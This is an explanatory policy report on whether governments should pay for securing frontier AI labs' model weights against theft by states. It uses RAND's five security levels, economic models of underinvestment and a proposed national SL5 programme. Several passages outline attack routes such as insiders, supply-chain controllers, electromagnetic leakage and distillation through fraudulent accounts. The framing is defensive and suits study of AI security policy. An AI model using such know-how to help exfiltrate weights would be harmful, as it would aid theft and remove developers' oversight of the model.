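# Proposals for governments to fund or share the cost of securing frontier AI labs

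## What has to be protected, from whom, and who pays now

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Criminals might try to steal these files, but the intelligence services of the most capable states are better placed to succeed, and keeping them out may take more money and knowledge than a company has. Researchers and policy groups have therefore proposed that governments pay for some of the defence, build it jointly with the companies, or supply it themselves. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear plants, airports, telephone networks and chip factories. The merit of the proposals for AI depends first on what a thief would take, how capable the thief is, and what the companies' present defences can stop.

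### Model weights

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, put the storage size of a frontier model in the terabytes in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Much of the vocabulary used in this debate comes from that report.

Almost all of a model's large costs come before its weights exist. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), an advocacy brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate of up to $400 million for a single large training run in 2024. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate (a token is a word or a piece of one).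 A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might work out from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can strip out the safety training the developer built in before release. The developer also cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Mistral and Meta. These were public leaks rather than secret thefts by a foreign intelligence service, but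 they show that weights can get out.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers another target for theft, the techniques and design know-how behind the models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can be very valuable. Staff can also reveal a method in conversation. Weights are easier to guard because the files are huge, a company can keep them in a few places, and most staff who use a model never need to read the files in full. This is partly why RAND chose to concentrate on weights. Weight theft is a concern only for models that a developer keeps closed, since published weights are already available.

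### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies for its 2024 report. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It listed 38 ways to get access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for each class. It also defined a Security Level (SL) to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes and budgets.

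| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
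| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already has, which for a state includes decades of infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND points out that a state can reuse its tools, so another attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Budgets are also a poor measure of the threat from insiders. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget, but RAND places such people in the SL3 class because they already have access.

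Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, the company reduces the number of people who can access the weights, runs a programme against insider threats and sets up two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and critical protections in hardware, on the assumption that a state will get past any software. One of its measures is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted while processing it. SL5 calls for eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights not in production use, hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified material.

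RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top security level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Much of the later case for government involvement starts from that judgement. SL5 is also still being defined. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) presented only a first revision of a standard for it.

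RAND's security level definitions guarantee less than they may seem to. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart that level's class of attacker, whereas SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can thwart most operations by its class of attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, objects that "likely" has no probability attached, so two companies could mean different things by the same level.

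RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, including states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Either view, if correct, would weaken the case for publicly funding the highest levels of security. Companies would need far less help if the first group is right, and the money would buy little protection if the second is. The proposals depend on an assumption between these two views, that a company cannot reach SL5 alone but can do so with a government.

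### Where the developers stand

Reliable information about the labs' current security levels is scarce. In May 2025, Thiergart said that none was public and gave her own estimate. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people working to make SL5 available to American labs. She deals with the companies directly, which gives her estimate some credibility, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

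The companies' own publications tend to describe targets. The 2025 review of safety policies quotes one developer as setting its protection against misuse "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", but this doesn't prove that the company has met that aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices at the lower levels, and their claim covers the protection of know-how as well as weights.

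All of this is consistent with most labs having defences around SL2 or SL3, which are enough to stop professional hackers and perhaps organised crime. They are much too weak to stop the kind of attack RAND thinks a state could mount. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the most advanced American models as "currently vulnerable to theft" by the Chinese Communist Party.

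### What is proven and what people suspect

A single employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*, 2026). He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The Justice Department called the conviction the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China (The Washington Times, 2026).

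The stolen documents covered AI hardware, including Google's own AI chips, graphics processors and networking equipment, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). This information was valuable, though it was not a model. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. Mahmood goes further than the conviction for economic espionage and writes that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, while Reuters names the two companies as the intended beneficiaries.

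On RAND's scale, an insider like Ding is an SL3 threat. The measures that might have stopped him are ones a large company can adopt by itself, and his conviction is little evidence for or against the need for a government-backed SL5.

In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee about the threat from foreign states. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at the frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat and that the long effort against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying. In Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the witnesses described intentions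 and gaps in protection but cited no confirmed theft of weights.

Mahmood cites interviews by the firm Gladstone AI in which lab employees reportedly said that states regularly steal frontier weights. This claim is second-hand, and no public evidence supports it. Attempted intrusions are better documented. OpenAI has reported that its staff have received personalised phishing emails from a Chinese group known as SweetSpecter since at least 2024.

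Distillation is a separate complaint from theft, though the two are often confused. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic counted over 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Mahmood repeats. The rival does not take the weights, so a better-guarded data centre would not end the practice.

The lack of a confirmed state theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may not notice a theft themselves, because copying leaves the original in place. This makes public spending harder to justify, since a government would have to commit money against a threat whose size it cannot publicly demonstrate, and could not easily show afterwards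 that the money had worked.

### Who pays, and what public help could look like

Developers and the cloud companies that host their models currently pay for security. The developers hire security staff and commission test attacks. The cloud companies guard the data centres, and Microsoft, according to CSET, also works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity. RAND wrote its security levels for AI organisations to implement themselves and left government support outside the report's scope, though it noted that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. Mahmood argues that companies have little incentive to reach the higher levels.

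Governments contribute a little, mostly in expertise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a programme for sharing information with industry, which has run practice exercises for AI incidents. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops good practice with the companies on what CSET describes as a low budget. A nuclear security agency in the Department of Energy tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but this does not protect the models from being copied. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but Defense One reports that it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

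Public help could go beyond this in five forms:

- Cash or research grants. A government pays companies or researchers to solve security problems; CSET would have the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community, DARPA and IARPA, fund work on secure ways of connecting users to a model.
- Joint construction. Government and companies design and build a highly secure facility together and divide the cost.
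- Exchange for land or permits. A company that reaches a stated security level gets a site, quicker approval or some similar benefit; Thiergart has suggested cheaper power and exemptions from building regulations.
- Services in kind. Agencies give companies threat intelligence, advice or test attacks by their own specialists, and no money changes hands.
- Purchase through contracts. A government buys AI services and makes security a condition of the sale, so that the contract price can cover some of the cost.

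## Why AI developers may spend too little on security

A company that would lose billions of dollars if someone copied its best model already has a reason to protect it, so advocates of public funding have to show that this reason is too weak. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report that defined the five security levels, makes this case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He argues that companies suffer only a fraction of the harm a compromised AI system could do. He also argues that they compete so closely that a firm falls behind if it alone spends heavily on security.

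The first argument concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants hidden access in an AI system for use in a future war. This doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. Mahmood makes a narrower version of the argument in his 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute. He says that theft by groups backed by the Chinese state is mainly a threat to national security, and that the companies do not bear all of that cost. Nevo wants a public programme of research and construction, while Mahmood wants government and industry to put strong security standards in place.

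The argument predates the current AI industry. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers told the White House that private firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because of externalities.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a foreign state has a 20% chance of stealing a developer's weights. The theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business and would cost society $100 billion, including the developer's loss. The developer could spend $3 billion on defences that would cut the chance of theft to 5%.

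Cutting the risk by 15 percentage points is worth $1.5 billion to the developer, half of the $3 billion the defences cost, so a developer that weighs the decision carefully and correctly still declines. The same cut is worth $15 billion to society, five times the cost. A government could make the defences worth buying for the developer by contributing slightly more than $1.5 billion, without covering the full cost.

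The defences are worth buying once the loss from a theft passes $20 billion, for the developer and for society alike. A developer that stood to lose $25 billion would buy them anyway, so a subsidy would add nothing, even though most of the harm would fall on others. If society stood to lose only $15 billion, nobody should buy them. An externality therefore justifies a subsidy only where the total loss is above $20 billion and the developer's own loss is below it. Whether real developers' own losses are below that threshold depends partly on how much revenue they have at stake.

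Economists have measured a gap of this kind in car theft. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device helps protect other people's cars too. In high-crime areas, an extra device brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, but buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. A similar estimate for model weights would be much less certain, because the damage would depend on what the thief did with them, perhaps years later.

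### The race between developers

Nevo's second argument would apply even to a developer that cared about the full $100 billion. Such a developer might still limit its security spending if that spending let a less careful rival release a better model first.

How much this matters depends on the price of security. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A company that spent that much on security while its rivals did not would be at a serious disadvantage. Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Ordinary good practice costs far less, so the race argument is weaker for the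 lower levels.

Security can also slow labs down. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that labs may see it as a constraint on development. The report cites former employees of frontier labs who described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a desire not to slow progress.

Nevo takes the companies' published commitments as further evidence. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By his account, OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A race would produce weak promises, but the externality argument also predicts them, and a company may have stronger defences than it promises in public.

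Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This made its restraint depend on its rivals' progress, much as Nevo's argument would predict.

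But a pause could make a developer lose its place in the market, a far greater loss than the money and time that most security measures take. A company can refuse to pause and still increase its security budget, and the revision is not evidence that Anthropic reduced its own. The revision supports the race argument for measures as burdensome as SL5 might be, but it is weak evidence about SL3.

### What is a public good and what is not

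Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be excluded from it. Some security work fits this definition well. Nevo proposes that the Pentagon's DARPA develop ways of proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, in a form that organisations without specialists could use. Once the agency publishes such a method, every developer can apply it without using it up. A company that invented and published the method would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. It would therefore have too little reason to do the research, even if it had to pay for all the damage from a theft of its own weights.

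Guards at one company's data centre provide a private good rather than a public one, because they can't protect another building at the same time and the company decides what they protect. Their work also has outside benefits, since it helps protect the rest of the country.

Other kinds of help fall between these cases. Many companies can act on the same warning about an attack, but an intelligence agency can withhold it from those without security clearances. A highly secure data centre has limited room, so its operator has to choose whose models to host.

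Everyone in a country benefits if a hostile state fails to obtain a dangerous model, and in that sense the result of good security is a public good. This doesn't settle who should pay for a lab's guards, because public money for guards may only replace some of what the company would have spent anyway. Public money for open research, by contrast, produces something that companies would otherwise undersupply, whatever their own risk of theft.

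### When one company's security depends on another's

The worked example had only one developer. If several developers have models of nearly equal ability, a state that wants such a model needs to steal only one.

Economists classify such situations by how individual efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates this with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, where there are several walls, on the highest one. If total effort matters, the builder with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, the others free-ride, and total effort is too low. If the lowest point matters, the builder with the least to gain relative to cost determines everyone's safety, and the others gain nothing by building higher.

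Keeping a capability away from a foreign state seems to depend on the least secure developer that has it. If four of five developers with equally good models reach SL5 and the fifth stays at SL2, the state will steal from the fifth, and the money the other four spent will have bought the country very little. Each of the four still has a private reason to guard its own model, but a weaker one, because a thief can compete with it using the fifth developer's model.

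Varian also found that identical builders who all depend on the wall's lowest point choose the right height without any intervention. However, his calculation counts only the builders' own losses. If outsiders were also harmed, the builders would again choose too low a height.

Kunreuther and Heal ask how one firm's choice changes what the next firm will do, and their main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. In their two-airline illustration, an airline without screening has a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000 from its own bags. An unscreened airline also exposes the other to a 10% chance of the same loss. Screening costs 185. The expected cost to one airline is then:

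| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It does not screen | 200 | 280 |

An airline saves money by screening bags if the other airline screens too. If the other does not, screening costs more than it saves, because a transferred bag could still destroy the plane that the screening protected. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Each would be 95 better off if both did, but neither wants to screen first.

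A small public subsidy could solve this problem. On these figures, slightly more than 5 would persuade one airline to screen regardless of what the other did, and the second would then screen at its own expense. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) generalises the point: the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest is also the cheapest group to persuade. If AI developers faced the same problem, a government could pay a few of them to invest in security and leave the others to follow.

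This approach works only within a range of costs. If screening cost 240, an airline would not buy it even if the other had, because it faces an expected loss of only 200 from its own bags. Both would still be better off if both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would have to pay or compel each airline to screen. If Ladish's guess about cost is anywhere near right, SL5 probably presents the same problem. SL3 is a better candidate for a small intervention.

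AI developers resemble the airlines only where an attacker can move from one company to the next. Ladish gives an example from defence, in which Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure firms working on the F-35 fighter and used that access to reach others. Kunreuther and Heal show that on a computer network, where one infected machine can spread a virus to all the rest, the incentive to protect a machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. With the airline figures, a firm connected to four unprotected firms would pay at most about 131 for its own protection, compared with 180 if it were connected to only one.

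Developers whose systems are separate look more like houses on a street, where a burglar who sees an alarm on one house tries another. If a burglar is certain to rob one of five equally tempting houses, the first alarm raises the risk to each of the other four from a fifth to a quarter, which gives their owners more reason to buy alarms too. One careful developer might therefore encourage the rest to improve, the opposite of Nevo's race to the bottom. But the first alarm doesn't reduce the number of burglaries on the street, since the burglar still robs a house.

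### How much security is worth buying

If a possible loss is large enough, almost any spending can seem justified. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, show why a firm should usually spend much less than it expects to lose. They write *L* for the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, and *v* for the probability that an attack would succeed without further investment. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending an amount *z* reduces the probability of success to *S(z,v)*, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

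[*v* − *S(z,v)*] × *L* − *z*

The firm stops spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. For two broad classes of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss and is usually well below that.

*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) later added losses to outsiders, which raise the best amount to spend by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. In the invented example, the developer's expected loss is $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $0.7 billion. The expected loss to others is $18 billion, which adds at most $6.6 billion to the limit for society as a whole. The $3 billion defences are therefore far above the developer's own limit but well within society's.

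Gordon and Loeb also find that a firm may do best to concentrate on protecting moderately vulnerable information and leave its most vulnerable information unprotected, because protecting that costs too much. This could explain why a sensible developer stops at SL2 or SL3. Keeping criminals out is worth the money, but a top-priority state operation may be so hard to stop that spending a little more against it seems pointless.

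The 37% limit shouldn't be used to set a budget for SL5. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that is indifferent to risk, a single decision, and a threat that stays the same whatever the firm does, but a state can change its methods when it meets resistance. They also assume that even a small investment helps, but SL5 needs large, indivisible investments such as an isolated network. Gordon and Loeb say the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. Even for ordinary firms, the limit has exceptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on the model, reports that mathematicians extended the result to many more functions but other researchers found cases where it fails.

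Varian allows the attacker to respond, and his result is less gradual. In his model, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. A wealthy state that badly wants an AI model has a low ratio. A developer's ratio is higher if it counts only its own losses than if it counts everyone's. Public money could achieve much more if it lowered the developer's costs enough to bring its ratio below the attacker's than if the same sum fell short of that.

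### Reasons to doubt the size of the problem

Mitch and colleagues set out the case that companies already have enough reason to act. The leading labs want to protect their property and reputations, several have published security frameworks, and many have the money and expertise needed. This case is persuasive for protection against criminals but less persuasive for protection against states, because a company can guard its own property sensibly and still leave society exposed.

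Reputation is a weak incentive when outsiders can't observe security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper updated in 2024, models firms whose clients cannot see how much they spend on security. In the model, firms try to signal their spending to attract clients but still invest too little. According to Mahmood, security staff at AI companies report pressure not to tell policymakers about major weaknesses.

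Another doubt is how much a thief would gain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that models with openly published weights trail the best closed models by about four months, and Mahmood puts the American lead over China at seven months. On either figure, the thief gets early access to something that will soon be available anyway, so a theft does less harm than the model's full value suggests. In the worked example, though, the harm would have to fall from $100 billion to below $20 billion before the defences stopped being worthwhile. A state that can steal each new model as it appears also stays at the frontier permanently. A short lead reduces the developer's own loss from a theft, and so its willingness to pay for security.

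Distillation is a harder problem, because the rival trains on a model's answers and never needs the weights. Mahmood attributes over 13 million exchanges, most of those Anthropic counted, to one Chinese developer, MiniMax. He also argues that repeated distillation explains why Chinese models stay consistently a few months behind. If he is right, rivals would keep their main way of copying ability even after a government had paid to secure the weights. A distilled model is only an imitation, though, and developers can limit suspicious accounts or degrade the answers they receive, although they don't catch every one. Protecting weights still prevents the theft of an exact copy, but it's worth less while a rival can get much of the same ability by querying the model.

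### Subsidy, liability or mandate

Even if developers spend too little, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should make up the difference. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a fine for failing to invest creates the same incentive as a subsidy for investing. The government has to pay the subsidy, but a firm that complies never pays the fine. Liability could also work in principle. A developer that had to compensate others for their $90 billion loss would face the whole $100 billion loss, so it would buy the $3 billion defences at its own expense. In the Bank of Canada model, either a minimum standard or a law that shifts losses from clients to firms corrects the underinvestment.

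Liability is poorly suited to secret theft by a state. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had carried the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie and where the bag came from. A court would find it harder still to trace damage done by a foreign government to weights copied years earlier, especially if the developer had never noticed the theft. A company also can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Varian shows that where safety depends on the weakest participant, making firms pay for every failure does not generally produce the right level of care. Courts instead have to define adequate care and charge only firms that fall short of it, and for AI security somebody would first have to write that standard.

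A mandate addresses the race argument more directly than a subsidy to one company, because every competitor under the rule must spend too. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance. They also expect these standards to burden industry the most, especially small firms, and possibly to help foreign developers who face no similar rules. Governments may also fail to enforce or update their rules. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing American health-data rules fell by 30% while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The US government also went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which of the regimes they studied had produced the best security, because too little data was public.

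Companies also can't comply with a mandate to install something that nobody knows how to build. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was still out of reach, so a law requiring it immediately would in effect have banned frontier models. The argument for public money is much stronger in this case, because research could make compliance possible and much of that research is a public good. Nevo wants the government to help develop the tools now, and says it could later require their adoption, reward it or leave it voluntary. A government could accept his reasoning, pay for the research and then make developers install the results at their own expense.

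## The proposed national programme for Security Level 5

Nevo wants the American government to spend two to three years developing the means to reach SL5. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate the work. The departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy would take part, along with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies. Nevo says each measure would be worth taking on its own, so agencies need not wait for the White House to organise the whole programme.

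He divides the work into five areas. CISA in the table is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Area | Main agencies | What they would do | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, DARPA | Give companies better ways to find flaws in their code; develop tools to rewrite and verify it | Advises, and pays for research |
| Hardware | NSF, DARPA, CISA or CAISI, Commerce | Develop tamper-resistant equipment, run test sites, map supply chains | Pays for research, shares technology |
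| Personnel | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Design background checks and rules on access to weights | Advises |
| Facilities | Defense, Energy, CAISI, Homeland Security, Commerce | Study, test and build secure data centres | Pays and builds |
| Integrated operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack AI systems to test them; share intelligence on threats | Supplies services |

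### Tools, suppliers and staff

A leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, too many to check by hand. The NSA and CISA would share techniques for analysing that code, including the outside components it depends on. DARPA would extend an existing programme, TRACTOR, which translates software from the C programming language into Rust, which prevents many common security flaws. The government would pay to develop these tools, but Nevo does not say who would pay to apply them to a company's own code.

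The government already has hardware techniques for preventing tampering and signal leakage, some of which it has been reluctant to share. Nevo proposes that it license them or fund small firms to adapt them for the market. NSF and DARPA would also bring new protections to at least level 5 on the Technology Readiness scale, which is unrelated to RAND's security levels. At that level, components work in a realistic test but are still several steps short of a finished product, so a chip company would have to complete the development.

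The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from. The government might then invest in domestic production of critical parts, or stockpile them as it does oil. Harris and Harris (2025) give an example of the supply-chain risk in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the firm Gladstone AI. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are switched off. An attacker who compromised these controllers could reach a large share of the world's AI data centres. Harris and Harris suggest that DARPA develop a secure alternative and that the government guarantee to buy it.

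Background checks need legal authority more than money. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Nevo accepts that screening may need exceptions in employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out five tiers of private vetting, which they describe as the closest a company can get to government clearance. They leave open whether this vetting would be enough to keep out a foreign state's agents.

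The fifth area would expand services that agencies already offer on a small scale. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

### Government-owned data centres

Most of the money would go on buildings. Nevo thinks it unlikely that anyone will build an SL5 data centre without the government's support. He proposes three steps:

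1. **A feasibility study.** CAISI and the departments of Defense and Energy would find out whether existing buildings could be converted, what a new one would need, and which legal powers and operating model would suit it.
2. **Small prototypes.** Defense or Energy would fund or run sites that can run trained models but not carry out the main stage of training. These would test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive government work. They would also serve as emergency shelters for any model whose importance became clear only after training.
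3. **Full-scale centres.** Defense or Energy would lead joint construction with AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. The government would own the centres, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo puts the cost of the third step at "tens of billions" of dollars. This is the only cost figure in his proposal, and he doesn't divide it between government and companies or say whether it includes chips. Belfield estimates that a cluster of a million leading chips, drawing a gigawatt of power, would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion without special protection. Nevo's figure is therefore roughly the price of one large AI data centre, and much of it may be for equipment that a developer would have bought anyway.

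The cost to taxpayers would depend on how much rent the developers paid to use the centre, which Nevo's essay does not discuss. If the rent covered the chips and power, the public would bear only the extra cost of security. Otherwise, the government would be subsidising the developers' computing as well.

Harris and Harris doubt that an existing data centre could be upgraded to Security Level 5, which would be the cheapest possible outcome of the feasibility study. They report that several teams are studying the question and have tentatively concluded that it could not. One obstacle is that the servers must stand well away from the walls, because a spy can work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions. Harris and Harris do not name the teams or publish their work, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

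Prototypes look more achievable than they did when Nevo wrote. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 site that runs trained models, and says that companies or governments could build one today with proven technology. Nobody has yet tested that claim on a working building, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, uses devices that let data travel in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most sensitive components behave as intended. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

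A site that only runs models would also leave their weights exposed during training. Before reaching the emergency shelter, the weights would spend months in the developer's less secure data centre, where a capable state could copy them. The shelter would not suit the main use that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5, which is protecting a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, because such a lab would need to train models and run experiments behind the same defences.

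### Developing the tools now and deciding later

Nevo wants the country to have the option of moving to SL5, which he calls "optionality", without asking developers to do so immediately. Strong security takes years to build, but a model's strategic importance could become clear much sooner. A government that waited until then to start would leave the model exposed until the work was finished. If the tools already existed, developers could install them much faster, and security measures they might never need wouldn't slow them down in the meantime.

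To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 30% chance that SL5 becomes necessary within a few years, and that having the tools ready would then avoid $20 billion of harm, net of installation costs. The option would be worth $6 billion, so developing the tools for $2 billion would be a good investment. If only a third of the tools still worked with the equipment then in use, and the benefit fell in proportion, the option would be worth $2 billion and the government would only break even. In practice the benefit might fall faster, because one missing layer of security is enough for an attacker.

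The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has adopted the same aim and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. Its draft standard concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organisation's skills. But a lab can move into a secure building within six months only if the building already exists. Nevo's claim that optionality does not slow AI progress is convincing for research into software tools but weaker for buildings and chips, which require committing money, land and engineers before anyone knows whether the country will need them.

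Nevo says that companies could install the tools themselves, or that government agencies could install them after receiving a model from a company, but he doesn't say who would pay for deployment in either case.

Equipment would be only part of that cost. Under the draft standard, a lab would develop its models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and physically limit how fast data could leave them, so that a thief who got past every other defence would still struggle to get the weights out. The lab would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A grant for equipment would not compensate a lab for research time lost to such rules.

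Optionality therefore postpones the race between developers rather than ending it. A lab that activated SL5 alone would fall behind when its lead mattered most. Belfield doubts that companies will move to SL4 or SL5 unless the government both requires and helps them and their competitors to do so. However, if a model's main value comes from the research it does inside the lab, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the company would lose fewer customers by cutting the model off from the internet than it would today.

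### Whether unused tools would keep up

Belfield expects developers to decide on the next generation of chips, clusters and models every one to two years, so a programme of two to three years could span as many as three generations.

Protections built into chips are the most likely to become outdated, because designers have to include them from the start. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. SL5 would require the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controlled the rest of the server. Commercial designs are also not built to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, and a lab cannot influence a chip's design if it approaches the manufacturer after the design is finished.

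Other investments would last longer. Walls and shielding don't depend on a particular chip, and a general method of verifying software still works when the software changes, although engineers have to repeat the proofs. A government could pay once for a building or a method, but it would have to keep paying for chip security or persuade manufacturers to make it a standard feature, so a two-to-three-year sprint would need a permanent programme to follow it.

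Faults in tools also go undiscovered if nobody uses them. Nevo's prototypes would help expose such faults because they would run real government work and face test attacks. They would give the best evidence of whether labs could activate SL5 within months.

### Plans to move development itself into a state-backed project

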